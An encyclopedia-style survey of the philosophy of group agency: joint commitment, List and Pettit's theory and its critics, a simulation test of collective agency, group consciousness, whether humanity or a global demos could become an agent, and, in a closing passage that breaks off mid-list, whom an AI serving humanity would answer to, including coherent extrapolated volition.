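Gilbert goes further, holding that people can be jointly committed without knowing of one another as individuals. A person might express readiness to join with "everyone who lives here", provided it is common knowledge that others are doing the same. In 1990 she was cautious about how far this extends, granting that an economic class, such as a country's blue-collar workers, is not always a plural subject. Asked whether every American forms one with every other, she questioned whether the population of the United States is a clear example of a social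 group.

Margaret Gilbert later applied her theory of joint commitment to politics in *A Theory of Political Obligation* (2006). According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she argues that to be a member of a political society is to have an obligation to uphold its political institutions, because such a society exists through its members' joint commitment. Citizens would each have to express readiness to uphold the institutions that make the laws, but they would not have to agree on each law.

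That makes a joint commitment among millions possible in principle, but it is hard to say who has entered into it. Voting or speaking of "our government" might express readiness, but people also vote just to keep a worse party out, and say "our government" just to identify which one they mean. Someone who has lived in a country since birth without expressing readiness is not a member in Gilbert's sense, even if she is legally a citizen, and under the theory her fellow citizens have no standing to rebuke her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Gilbert has worried that requiring open expression might limit what the theory can say about political obligation.

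Gilbert also allows that people can make a joint commitment under coercion. People who pledge allegiance under threat could then owe one another support for a tyrannical government. She can accept this because the obligation is not a moral one, and other considerations may outweigh it. But philosophers who ask whether citizens must obey the law usually want to know whether they have a moral duty to obey, and a joint commitment does not by itself give them one.

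## Whether the group's attitudes are really its own

The employee-owned company bought a guard that all three of its workers opposed buying. List and Pettit take cases like this as evidence that a group can have attitudes of its own. A skeptic can accept the facts of the case but argue that three workers and a rule for counting votes produced the result, and that "the company decided" is only shorthand for that.

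### What fixes a group's attitudes

Philosophers discuss this question in terms of supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ without a difference in the second. The picture on a screen supervenes on the pixels, because two screens with the same pixels show the same picture. List and Pettit accept that a group's attitudes supervene on facts about its members. Otherwise the same people could think and do exactly the same things while their group came to a different view, as if some outside force had intervened.

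Members' opinions on a proposition do not always determine the group's judgment on that proposition. In the contract case, a premise-based court can reverse its verdict when one judge changes her mind about the breach, even if every judge's opinion on liability stays the same.

In *Group agency and supervenience* (2006), List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgments depend on its members' judgments "setwise", not "proposition-wise". The group's judgment on a proposition depends on its members' whole sets of judgments, not just their judgments on that proposition. It also depends on the procedure for combining them. If the judges of two courts hold exactly the opinions of A, B and C, a court that votes on the premises finds the defendant liable, while a court that votes directly on liability does not.

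The argument for attributing attitudes to the group then has five steps:

1. A group that must answer connected questions consistently, whatever its members think, cannot settle each question by their opinions on that question alone.
2. Its judgment on a question can therefore differ from what most or all of its members think about it.
3. Two groups whose members have identical opinions can reach different judgments.
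4. So nobody can explain or predict what a group does from its members' opinions alone.
5. An adequate explanation must therefore refer to the group and its attitudes.

Step 5 is a stronger claim than step 4. An individualist can add the procedure to the explanation and point out that it works only because each member accepts it and expects the others to, which is also a fact about individuals. List and Pettit agree that a group contains nothing but individuals and their organization, so they need a further reason to speak of the group's attitudes.

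Some philosophers defend the view that a group's attitudes are its own by comparing its members to neurons. Suppose a woman walks to the kitchen because she wants tea. Many different patterns of neural activity could have amounted to that desire, and she would have gone to the kitchen with any of them. An accurate list of the neurons that fired would leave out this fact. Similarly, a company may sue a supplier because it believes that the supplier broke a contract, and it would have sued whatever combination of directors' votes had led to that belief.

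The philosopher Abraham Roth has examined whether the discursive dilemma makes group minds indispensable. The comparison with neurons supports a weaker claim. It gives us a reason to mention the company's belief when we ask whether the company would still have sued if its directors' opinions had been different. But the directors' opinions and the voting rule explain more about why the company holds that belief. In a 2012 symposium on *Group Agency*, Kurt Sylvan defended a position that can accept both explanations. On this view, groups really are agents, but facts about individuals account for everything about them. List and Pettit call this kind of realism redundant, as they do Hobbes's.

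Don Ross doubts that a group's attitudes must depend even on its members' whole sets of judgments. In *Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* (2006), he argues that it is probably enough for the group's rationality and some of the members' behavioral dispositions to influence each other systematically. The political party that promised a tax cut in January shows why this idea is appealing. By September, some members who voted for the cut may have left and others may have changed their minds, but the party still has the policy. A second party with the same current members and rules could have a different voting record and so a different policy. Defenders of supervenience can reply that past votes are also facts about individuals, and count them among the facts that fix the party's attitudes.

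### Strategic members and useful fictions

The philosopher Lars Moen rejects step 5. He grants that two groups whose members hold the same opinions can reach different judgments, but thinks the members' aims can explain the difference. In *Eliminating group agency* (2023), he argues that members vote strategically to gain control of their group, and that we can see this only if we stop treating the group as an agent. *Groups as fictional agents* develops the argument with three voters whose opinions follow the same pattern as in the contract case.

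If Judges B and C care most about the verdict, they vote against both premises, and the defendant wins even under the premise-based procedure. If each instead cares most about the premise she accepts, Moen expects both to vote for liability in a direct vote, because a finding of liability implies that there was both a contract and a breach.

| What B and C care about most | Verdict if the court votes on the premises | Verdict if it votes directly on liability |
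|---|---|---|
| The premises | liable | liable |
| The verdict | not liable | not liable |

In each row, the procedure makes no difference. Moen concludes that the judges' preferences determine the result, and that the procedure is just part of the environment in which they pursue those preferences. Whoever sets the agenda has further control. If Judge B puts only liability to the vote and the others vote honestly, the defendant wins. If B instead puts the premises to the vote, the court finds that there was a contract, as B believes.

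Moen combines this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's principle of parsimony, that we should attribute no more intelligence, rationality or consciousness to a system than we need to understand its behavior. If the members' aims explain what the group does, we don't need to attribute a mind to the group.

The table's result depends on B and C having the same kind of motive. Suppose B cares most about the premises and C about the verdict. If the court votes on the premises, B votes honestly and C votes no on both, so the court finds a contract but no breach and the defendant wins. If it votes directly on liability, B joins A in voting yes, as Moen predicts, and the defendant loses, so the procedure matters again. The prediction about B is also doubtful, because a vote for liability to get the contract recognized also implies a breach, which she thinks never happened.

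Real courts provide some evidence of how often members vote strategically. In *Eastern Enterprises*, the company won although a majority of the justices rejected each of its two arguments. The justices could have avoided this by shaping their stated views to fit the result, or the result to fit their views. Such cases are rare, however, so strategic voting may prevent many others.

Moen's second objection concerns truth. He describes a political party whose three members all believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming. Two of them oppose cutting emissions, so they vote against this proposition in order to deny the party a reason for cuts. The party now officially rejects something every member believes. If we treat the party as an agent that forms beliefs from evidence, it seems to have malfunctioned, but the members' motives easily explain the result.

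This is a good reason to look at the members when a group's judgments are puzzling, but the judgment can still be the party's. People also form false beliefs because they are convenient, and explaining how a person came to hold one doesn't make it someone else's. If the party writes its manifesto on the assumption that emissions are harmless, and its legislators vote accordingly, the judgment is guiding what the party does.

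Moen thinks groups are useful fictions, so he doesn't want people to stop talking about what groups believe. He uses Pettit's distinction between three kinds of fiction. Talk of a group's beliefs may be shorthand for its members' beliefs. It may give weight to the decisions of whoever speaks for the group, as when a dictator's wishes pass for the nation's. Or it may simplify a model, as when a theorist treats two countries as players to predict whether they will cut their defense spending.

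Pettit accepts that ascribing attitudes to the bond market is only a metaphor, but he denies this of a well-organized company. If treating a company as an agent reliably predicts what it will do in varied circumstances, he thinks it really is an agent. Moen replies that a group's members, unlike neurons, are strategic agents, so their own purposes can explain the group's behavior. Members do differ from neurons in this way, so a group can fail to behave like an agent in ways that a person cannot. How often groups fail in these ways is an empirical question that examples with three voters cannot settle.

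### Recognizing what a group intends

Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts that groups act and have intentions, but denies that their intentions are always rational. He calls a group's intention rule-determined if a rule, such as majority voting, fixes it from the members' attitudes. No rule short of dictatorship always gives rational results, yet people confidently ascribe intentions to groups that use non-dictatorial rules. Flanagan therefore thinks the intentions we recognize in groups cannot all be both rational and rule-determined. List and Pettit assume that they are all rational, so they conclude that some are not rule-determined. Flanagan instead argues that they are all rule-determined, which is why he denies that they are always rational.

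Flanagan's reason is that we learn about a group's intentions differently from a person's. If I want to know whether a friend intends to move house, I can ask her. She has special access to her own mind, so neither of us needs to know anything about her neurons. He thinks a group has no such first-person access. When someone announces that a committee intends to sell its building, we can't tell whether the announcement is true until we know what makes an intention the committee's. If the committee decides by majority, we check how the majority voted. So we can identify a group's intention only through the rule that determines it.

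Pettit could answer with his idea of the authorized voice. When a party's conference votes for a tax cut, it makes the tax cut the party's intention, and outsiders can learn that intention by listening to the conference. Flanagan could respond that they listen to the conference only because they know the rule that gives it authority. But a rule about who speaks for the party is different from a rule that turns the members' opinions into the party's. If the delegates find a contradiction and argue until they agree on how to remove it, outsiders can know what the party intends even though no formula derived the result from the delegates' first opinions.

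The reply works only if the delegates settle the matter by discussion. As Flanagan points out, List and Pettit's own example of a straw-vote procedure ends with a vote on which judgment to revise, and such a vote is just another rule. The vote can also fail to give an answer, because majorities may prefer revision A to B, B to C, and C to A, as in Condorcet's paradox.

Flanagan also notes that when a court's majority judgments conflict, the judges do not vote again on which one to revise, yet people still say what the court intended. His conclusion that group intentions are not wholly rational fits such courts. A court that never repairs its contradictions is less like a reasoning person than List and Pettit's theory suggests, but inconsistent intentions do not count against its being an agent, since people have them too.

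### Groups that talk before they vote

J. McKenzie Alexander and Julia Morley (2021) doubt that the conditions List and Pettit start from describe how real groups form judgments, or that groups have to satisfy them. They instead model deliberation, in which members may change their opinions before the votes are counted.

In the contract case, deliberation can remove the inconsistency. If Judge B persuades Judge C to share her whole view of the case, two of the three judges hold the same consistent opinions, so the majority's judgments cannot conflict. But deliberation can also make matters worse. If each judge deferred to the majority on each question separately, all three would adopt the court's inconsistent judgments, believing that there was a contract, that there was a breach, and that the defendant was not liable.

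List and Pettit can reply that their theorem concerns what a procedure can guarantee, not how groups behave, and that it applies to whatever opinions the members still hold after discussion. This reply defends the theorem better than it defends the claim that groups have attitudes of their own. If discussion usually removes the conflict, most groups will rarely have reason to adopt a view that their members reject.

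Gerald Gaus raised a related objection in the 2012 symposium. He described List and Pettit's approach as constructivist, because they start from standards that a rational group should meet and ask how to design a group that meets them. He contrasted it with an ecological approach, which studies how rules develop through social evolution. A rule might serve a group well for generations although nobody designed it to produce consistent judgments. List and Pettit's definition of a group agent allows such rules, because it depends on how the group functions rather than on who designed it.

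Two other contributors raised different problems. Fabrizio Cariani criticized List and Pettit's account of how well groups track the truth, and Rachael Briggs objected to their views about the value of giving groups legal rights and responsibilities. A company could have beliefs of its own even if both critics were right, though its beliefs might be unreliable and the law might have good reason to give it fewer rights.

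### A test based on prediction

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a behavioral test. A group counts as a collective agent if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behavior, including what it would do if someone changed its circumstances.

The test compares a detailed model that includes every member with a simple one that replaces them with a single agent. Each change to the detailed model, such as a tax that alters what the members want, must have a corresponding change to the simple model that leads to the same behavior. If every change does, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one.

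Without a further condition, even a rock would pass this test, because it behaves exactly like an agent that is equally happy with every outcome. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its way of acting changes with its circumstances. This condition is close to Pettit's requirement that a group agent be flexible. They prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if its members' ways of acting never change, provided that the simple model keeps all the information on which the group acts.

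Members can share a goal without acting as a single agent. Suppose that two friends want to meet. Each gets a benefit of 1 if they both go to the nearby café, 2 if they both go to a better one across town, and 0 if they miss each other. If each expects the other at the nearby café, neither can do better by going elsewhere, so they may well meet there. A single agent that controlled both friends would always choose the better café, so a pair that meets at the nearby one is not behaving like one agent. The pair would behave like one agent if each friend assumed that the other would adapt to her choice.

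A pair can also have a goal that neither part has. In a common type of machine-learning system, a critic learns to predict the reward that each action will bring, and an actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic's objective is an accurate prediction and the actor's is a high one, so neither aims at the reward itself. For a simple version that takes a single action, Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with one agent pursuing the reward is a valid abstraction of the two.

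They then apply the test to voting, using a simulated world of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country chooses how much to pollute. A citizen's payoff is

aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is her own country's pollution, Q is the whole world's, and a, b and d are numbers that differ from citizen to citizen. She benefits from her country's pollution, but less from each additional unit, and suffers from the world total. The simple model gives each country a payoff of the same form, with its own numbers A, B and D. If each country does the best it can given what the others do, its pollution is

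q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

so a country with a strong taste for pollution (a high A) pollutes more, and one that minds the world total (a high D) pollutes less.

The countries use one of three voting rules:

- Under a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) vote, named after three economists, citizens report their payoffs and the country chooses the level that maximizes the total. Payments between the citizens and the country ensure that nobody gains by lying.
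- Under median voting, the country adopts the middle one of its citizens' votes.
- Under a random dictator, the country picks one citizen by chance and follows her preferences.

To test the simple model, the researchers reduced citizens' taste for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They used the detailed model of all 1,000 citizens to calculate how much each country would then pollute. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate the citizens' new preferences into new preferences for the five countries, then used the simple model to predict pollution after 500 changes that the network had not seen.

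They measured the average gap between predicted and actual pollution, added up over the five countries. For comparison, they used a baseline that always predicts the original pollution levels.

| | VCG | Median voting | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error when countries are agents | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Error of the baseline | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Agent model compared with the baseline | 95.0% lower | 88.6% lower | 9.3% higher |

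The VCG result was almost certain in advance, because adding up the citizens' payoffs gives a payoff of exactly the form the simple model assumes. Each country therefore behaves like one agent, and the remaining error comes from the network. The median result is more informative, because a country that follows its middle voter was not guaranteed to respond to change as a single agent would.

The random dictator does badly because the country may follow a different citizen on each occasion, even though each citizen's preferences are perfectly coherent. By the same equations, a country that always followed the same citizen would fit the model exactly. List and Pettit would call that country's agency redundant, because its attitudes are the dictator's. The test therefore detects whether a group behaves like one lasting agent, but not whether its attitudes differ from every member's.

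The simulation also does not settle the dispute with Moen, who agrees that modeling groups as agents can be useful. It gives each country only one question to answer, so a discursive dilemma cannot arise. Jørgensen and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept and say that they put simplicity before realism. The simulation shows that how much a group behaves like an agent can be measured, and that the voting rule can greatly affect this. It does not estimate this for any real country, where citizens seldom vote directly on pollution and the model's payoffs might be wrong.

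### Attitudes without experience

Even if a company has beliefs and goals of its own, it may not feel anything. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) distinguishes two senses of consciousness. The first, awareness, is functional. An agent is aware of a fact if, roughly, it explicitly believes the fact and can use and report it. The second is experience, or what the philosopher Thomas Nagel called "what it is like" to be a creature, which includes the redness of a ripe tomato, the smell of mothballs and the feeling of pain.

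List thinks that group agents can certainly be aware. The FBI may be aware of some pieces of information in an investigation and not of others, and after a scandal an organization may turn its attention to reforming itself. Experience is harder to establish because it doesn't follow from how a being functions. We can imagine without contradiction a being, which philosophers call a zombie, that behaves and processes information exactly as a human does but has no experiences. A group could therefore pass every test of agency and still have no experiences.

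Most people seem to think that groups can have intentions without being conscious. In a 2007 study by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, participants were much less willing to ascribe conscious feelings to groups than to ascribe intentions to them. A later study by Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian suggests that this intuition varies somewhat between cultures. Huebner also points out that it is just as hard to imagine how a mass of neurons, blood and bone could be conscious as how a group could be, although we know that people are conscious.

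The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that if materialism, the view that everything is physical, is true, then the United States is probably conscious. A materialist needs some criterion for which physical systems have experiences. Schwitzgebel argues that if the criterion is broad enough to include small mammals and intelligent aliens, the United States probably meets it too, because its parts are so closely integrated.

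List answers with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. According to this theory, consciousness depends on how far a system's parts work together to carry information that they would not carry separately. When systems overlap, only the most integrated one is conscious. A company overlaps with the brains of its employees but is less integrated than they are, because each brain has billions of densely connected cells, while the employees exchange comparatively little information through speech and writing. The theory therefore implies that each employee is conscious and the company is not.

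List calls this argument tentative and conditional because the theory is controversial. Max Kramer thinks it is too quick even if the theory is right. In *What it might be like to be a group agent* (2021), he argues that groups could, at least in principle, integrate information in the way that consciousness might require, though a group's experience would probably be very different from its members'. Both could be right about different groups, since a group far more tightly connected than any present company might integrate information in the required way even if companies do not.

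List argues that groups' lack of conscious experience justifies treating them differently from individuals in ethics. A company can own property, make promises and pursue a goal that none of its members has. But if it feels nothing, bankruptcy can hurt its employees, customers and creditors without hurting the company itself.

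## Whether a public or all of humanity could become an agent

Companies and courts have rules for deciding and acting as groups, but humanity has hardly any. People still say that humanity must stop global warming, or that "the public" wants lower taxes. If only organized groups have judgments and goals of their own, such statements can at most describe what many individuals think or ought to do. But a population that is not yet an agent might be able to become one, and some populations seem much better placed to do so than others.

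### Who belongs, and whether they can act together

List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009), in *Can there be a global demos?*, examine this possibility in terms of a *demos*, the people who rule in a democracy. Most earlier writers defined a demos by its membership. Some included everyone a decision might affect, while others included only people with a shared culture or identity. On climate change, the first definition would include all of humanity, while the second would usually make each nation a separate demos.

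Another option is to include everyone whom a law coerces. In *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, Valentini considers a state that allows nuclear power stations close to its border. The law does not coerce people across the border, but it may affect their lives much more than a seat belt rule affects the state's own citizens.

List and Koenig-Archibugi think that all of humanity is a reasonable candidate for a demos on global issues. But deciding who belongs to a demos doesn't establish that its members can act as a group. After the 2003 invasion, for example, Iraqis' divisions at first prevented them from governing themselves as one people, however desirable that was. List and Koenig-Archibugi therefore also require what they call the capacity for democratic agency. A population has this capacity if people could organize it democratically so that it functions as a state-like group agent.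 Such an agent may handle only some issues, but a population that only a dictator could hold together doesn't qualify.

A population with this capacity is not yet an agent. If it could support a state but has no institutions, it cannot sign a treaty or break a promise, and Hobbes would have called it a multitude. List and Koenig-Archibugi hold that even in a working democracy the agent is the state, and the demos is one component of it.

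On their account, a population has the capacity to be an agent if, with the right institutions, it would function as one in some feasible circumstances. They think the population of the European Union has moved towards meeting this condition, while Yugoslavia's failed to meet it as the country broke up. They accept that people can reasonably disagree about what is feasible. What counts as feasible matters a great deal, because almost any population might qualify with enough time and luck.

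### Measuring coherence and cohesion

List and Koenig-Archibugi suggest two practical tests, external coherence and internal cohesion. A population is externally coherent if an observer can ascribe consistent preferences to it by some democratic standard, such as majority opinion. It is internally cohesive if its members have enough in common to accept the group's decisions and carry them out.

They propose to measure coherence by how rarely majority preferences run in a circle, as they do in Condorcet's paradox. Suppose that the world is equally divided among three views on cutting greenhouse gas emissions:

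| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | all countries cut | only rich countries cut | no country cuts |
| One third | only rich countries cut | no country cuts | all countries cut |
| One third | no country cuts | all countries cut | only rich countries cut |

Two-thirds prefer cuts by all countries to cuts by rich countries only, two-thirds prefer cuts by rich countries only to no cuts, and two-thirds prefer no cuts to cuts by all countries. These majority preferences form a cycle, so there is no coherent answer to what the world wants.

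Such circles seem to be rare in political elections. *BallotRank* (2026) reports that in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, one candidate would have beaten every other in a head-to-head vote. The same was true of only about 74 percent of 22,309 polls, many of them small, on a free online voting service. Neither set of votes shows how people in different countries would rank global policies.

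A population can also be coherent without being cohesive. If the people who want only rich countries to cut emissions grew to 51 percent of the world, the majority's preferences would no longer be circular, because the majority would share one ranking. But the other 49 percent would disagree with them as much as before.

List and Koenig-Archibugi look mainly for meta-agreement, which is agreement on what a dispute is about. They do not expect people to hold the same opinions, except perhaps on fundamentals such as a constitution. One sign of meta-agreement is that the options can be placed along a line so that each person has a favorite and likes the others less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Single-peaked preferences resemble unidimensional alignment and likewise prevent majorities from contradicting one another.

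The proposed measure of cohesion is the share of people in the largest subgroup whose preferences fit a single line. In the emissions example, the line could run from no cuts, through cuts by rich countries, to cuts by all. The people in the last row of the table do not fit because they like both ends better than the middle, so the score is two-thirds, the lowest possible with three options if nobody is indifferent between any of them. List and Koenig-Archibugi compare their measures to a simple medical test, which can support a diagnosis but not prove it.

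### The International Criminal Court

Their case study is the creation of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. Governments negotiated its founding treaty between 1995 and 1998 and fell into three main camps. List and Koenig-Archibugi inferred each camp's full ranking from the arguments its members made:

| Camp | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
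|---|---|---|---|
| "Like-minded" states | strong, independent court | court under the UN Security Council | weak court or none |
| "Conservative" states | weak court or none | strong, independent court | court under the UN Security Council |
| "Restrictive" states | court under the UN Security Council | weak court or none | strong, independent court |

The conservative states feared that great powers would use the court against weaker countries, so they preferred even a strong court to one that the Security Council controlled. The restrictive states worried that an independent court might indict their soldiers. An early vote could have produced a cycle, with every option losing to another. In July 1998, however, 120 governments voted for a treaty close to the like-minded states' position, 7 voted against it, and 21 abstained.

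List and Koenig-Archibugi attribute the change partly to discussion. The like-minded states organized regional conferences and made little use of threats or rewards, and a coalition of more than 800 non-governmental organizations offered small delegations legal advice and translations. But the conference chair also influenced the result by proposing a single package that included concessions to governments that had doubts.

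The case is weaker evidence of cohesion than of coherence. Many states without a clear position joined the like-minded camp, while the other two camps failed to grow. That shift would raise the share of governments whose preferences fit a single line even if nobody came to see the question differently. List and Koenig-Archibugi also use governments' positions as a stand-in for public opinion, which they admit is questionable. The treaty also did not unite the world behind the court, since China, India, Russia and the United States have not joined, and in 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on several of its judges.

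### What discussion does to disagreement

Better evidence about ordinary citizens comes from Deliberative Polls. Organizers interview a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing material, and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small moderated groups and question experts and policymakers, then answer the original questions again. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) compared participants' rankings before and after nine such polls covering thirteen issues.

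On average, the share of participants whose preferences fit a single line rose by 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rise was confined to issues that had not already received a great deal of public attention:

| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (Texas electricity policies, sharing tax revenue around New Haven) | 7 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Moderate (broad goals for Texas electricity) | 3 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
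| High (the British monarchy, Australia's head of state, New Haven's airport) | 3 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the lowest possible share depends on the number of options. The largest increase, from 0.52 to 0.80, concerned whether towns around New Haven should share property tax revenue. The four options had a natural order, from full local control to compulsory sharing.

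Discussion did not generally lead participants to agree on what to do. In one Texas poll, 69 percent of those who named a first choice initially chose wind or solar power. After discussion, 51 percent chose conservation and 29 percent chose wind or solar, so first choices were more divided. But the share of participants whose rankings fit one line rose from 0.41 to 0.56. List and colleagues suggest that discussion can reveal a trade-off by which people can order the options. People may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still, then disagree about how much to pay for cleaner power.

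Learning seems to affect how the share changes. List and colleagues divided the participants in six of the polls by how much they knew at the end. The share rose by an average of 0.15 among the better informed and 0.05 among the less informed. On the issues that had received the most attention, it rose by 0.08 among the better informed but fell by 0.11 among the less informed.

This is more encouraging for a town that must settle an obscure question about taxes than for humanity, because climate change and war are among the most discussed subjects in the world. Every sample in the study already had an option that beat or tied with all the others before the weekend began, so the polls show discussion making circles less likely but not removing existing ones. Each sample had between 132 and 343 people from one country or region, and most of the public never takes part in such a weekend.

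Discussion can also create irrational group preferences. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021) simulated it on a computer and found that this tended to happen when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions. Fishkin, who co-wrote the study of Deliberative Polls, argues in *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical* (2025) that real cases show deliberation can reduce polarization. That is compatible with the Texas result, since people can spread out over more options while hostile camps move closer together.

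### What a structure for humanity would need

Even a coherent and cohesive population needs an organizational structure to become a group agent. For humanity, the structure would have to supply six things, which existing bodies have to very different degrees:

| What is needed | Stable democracy | European Union | United Nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership rule | citizenship law | citizenship of any of the 27 member states | 193 member states, with no individual members |
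| Agenda | whatever the constitution allows | powers that the treaties list | almost any international question, but few binding decisions |
| Way to restore consistency | courts, and a constitution that overrides other laws | a Court of Justice, and EU law that overrides national law | no court with general power to review decisions |
| Members' acquiescence | most citizens obey the law and pay taxes | governments mostly comply, and may leave, as Britain did in 2020 | governments often ignore decisions they dislike |
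| Authorized voice | parliament and government | clear on trade, weaker on foreign policy, where each government usually has a veto | the Security Council, unless one of five permanent members uses its veto |
| Power to act | taxes, police and an army | a budget of about 1 percent of members' income, and national police | dues that members often pay late, and troops they choose to lend |

A country can have a state and still lack the structure that group agency requires. In Sudan, the army and a paramilitary force went to war in 2023, and each later backed its own government, so the country no longer had a single body authorized to speak for it. A dictatorship may meet every requirement for group agency, but this does not show that its population could govern itself democratically.

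The UN is a group agent on some questions at most. On February 24, 2025, its General Assembly passed a resolution that blamed Russia for invading Ukraine. On the same day, the Security Council passed one that called for peace without blaming anyone. The two resolutions do not strictly contradict each other, but no body had the authority to decide which one expressed the UN's view.

Koenig-Archibugi (2024), in *The Universal Republic*, notes that helping to enforce international law is still essentially voluntary, and that the permanent members' veto in the UN Security Council is undemocratic. A stronger voting system alone would not solve the enforcement problem. Macdonald, in *Democratizing Global ‘Bodies Politic’*, argues that democratic theorists have concentrated on the demos and neglected "public power", the institutional ability to carry out what the demos decides. Because that ability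 is spread across many state and non-state institutions, Macdonald favors democratic control of several global institutions over a single world government. This might give people more control over each institution, but the institutions could adopt conflicting policies, with nothing to reconcile them.

### "No global demos, no global democracy"

Skeptics often argue that global democracy cannot work because there is no global people. Brock (2011), in *Global Governance*, describes a version from the philosopher Will Kymlicka, who argues that democracy needs trust and a willingness to make sacrifices, which depend on a shared identity. Members of Greenpeace in different countries may make sacrifices for the environment, but that doesn't give them a reason to make sacrifices for ethnic minorities whose practices harm it, whereas fellow citizens with opposing aims at least share a nation. Kymlicka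 also thinks people need a common language to deliberate.

Valentini distinguishes four readings of the slogan "no global demos, no global democracy". Without a global demos, global democracy might be undesirable, infeasible now, infeasible at any time, or achievable only with morally unacceptable consequences. She accepts only that it is infeasible now. She argues that this does not make it a bad ideal, because we may pursue an ideal that we can reasonably hope to approach, even without a proven route. For example, when slavery was widespread, nobody could have shown conclusively how to abolish it or what would replace it, yet abolition was worth pursuing.

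Kymlicka's argument is strong evidence for Valentini's claim about the present. It supports the claim that global democracy will never be feasible only if shared identity must come before shared institutions and cannot grow out of them. Valentini's test is permissive, since it establishes that the ideal deserves attention but not how much effort to spend on it.

Koenig-Archibugi goes further and imagines a universal republic, a democratic federal state with its own taxes and means of enforcement. It would deal with citizens directly, and any population that freely elected its representatives could join. To test whether it could last, he built a statistical model of how long democracies have survived in most of the world's countries over 120 years, using geographical, economic, cultural and social factors. He then used the model to estimate how long democracy would last in a hypothetical country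 with the whole world's values for those factors.

He concludes that the evidence gives reasons to think the republic could be achieved and could last, but he does not estimate how likely that is. The simulation is a more useful answer to Kymlicka than a purely philosophical one, because a critic can change an assumption and run it again. But it treats the world as one very large country, and no country in the data had billions of citizens or lacked neighbors. The data are therefore limited evidence on whether a world republic would become a "soulless despotism" and collapse into anarchy, as Immanuel Kant feared even though he thought reason demanded one.

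### Whether humanity can have obligations

If humanity is not an agent, it may seem strange to say that it ought to stop global warming. Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, accepts that humanity is able to do things. It can make the Earth uninhabitable, although no individual can. It would keep this ability if one person could no longer afford to fly and another acquired the means to cut down forests. The ability also helps explain events that come about through many people's connected choices. But Collins denies that humanity has any obligations:

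1. Groups that are not agents cannot make decisions.
2. Only something that can make decisions can have an obligation.
3. Therefore groups that are not agents cannot have obligations.

To defend the first premise, she considers ways billions of people might seem to decide something together. Suppose that every human being decides to help halt climate change. Each person has then made a decision, and nothing is left for humanity to decide. If only a majority decided to help, that could count as humanity's decision only under a rule that gave the majority this authority, and humanity has no such rule. Persuading one another or saying "I will if you will" does not produce a joint decision either. A driver may decide to turn left if the car in front does, but the two drivers have not decided together.

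The second premise rests on the idea that obligations guide action. We address demands to people, companies and states, which can respond by deciding, but not to volcanoes or infants. One might object that humanity has an obligation but also an excuse for not fulfilling it. Collins replies that an excused person still owes something, such as an apology, while something that cannot decide owes nothing.

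Other philosophers hold that the members of an unorganized group can have an obligation jointly, so nobody needs to attribute it to the group. Collins thinks this still fails to respect the link between obligation and decision-making when the group is as large as humanity. Even if she is right, much responsibility remains, because governments and companies can decide to cut emissions, and individuals can help build organizations that could decide more. Humanity's capacity to become an agent does not give it obligations now, just as an infant does not have obligations because she will grow up.

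### Benefiting humanity and obeying it

The same distinction matters for an AI system that is supposed to serve humanity. A beneficiary is someone whose interests another agent is meant to promote, and a principal is a person or body whose instructions an AI is meant to act on. A child can be the beneficiary of a trust without being able to instruct the trustee. When the World Health Organization led the campaign that eradicated smallpox, humanity was the beneficiary, but the organization's member governments gave the instructions.

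Brock's discussion of democracy suggests that this need not be second best. She argues that a conception of democracy based on people's interests is often preferable at the global level to one based on their agency, for instance when the agency-based conception would leave some people's interests unprotected. She also requires accountability. An AI that served humanity directly would be accountable to nobody unless some organized body could inspect and correct it, much as a court can hold to account a trustee who cheats a child.

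There are at least three bodies or sources of direction that such an AI might follow:

| | Who can give instructions | What people can do if they object |
|---|---|---|
| An existing state | its government | vote, sue or campaign, if the state allows it |
| A world federation that nobody has built | nobody yet | nothing within the federation |
| A computed will of humanity | nobody | nothing, unless the designers add a way to object |

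A state can give the clearest instructions, but it represents only a small part of humanity. A government may order an AI to do something that harms foreigners or, if the government is not democratic, its own citizens. An agreement among several states would include more people, but only to the extent that their governments represent them.

An AI could help campaigners draft a constitution for a world federation, but it would be acting for the campaigners. It could not carry out the federation's wishes before the federation existed, because a group's judgments depend partly on its procedure. In the emissions example, the same population would adopt different policies depending on the order of voting. Until people choose the federation's rules, there may be no fact about what it would want, and an AI that claimed to know would be following whatever rules its designers had assumed.

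### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed giving a superintelligent AI a will to follow that no organized agent holds. He called it humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. *Positive Alignment* (2026) explains the motive. People's present wishes are probably confused, biased and sometimes self-destructive, so the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, were wiser and had longer to deliberate. In outline, the AI would

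1. predict what each person would want under those better conditions,
2. look for wishes on which these improved versions of people agree, and
3. act on those wishes and leave other matters alone.

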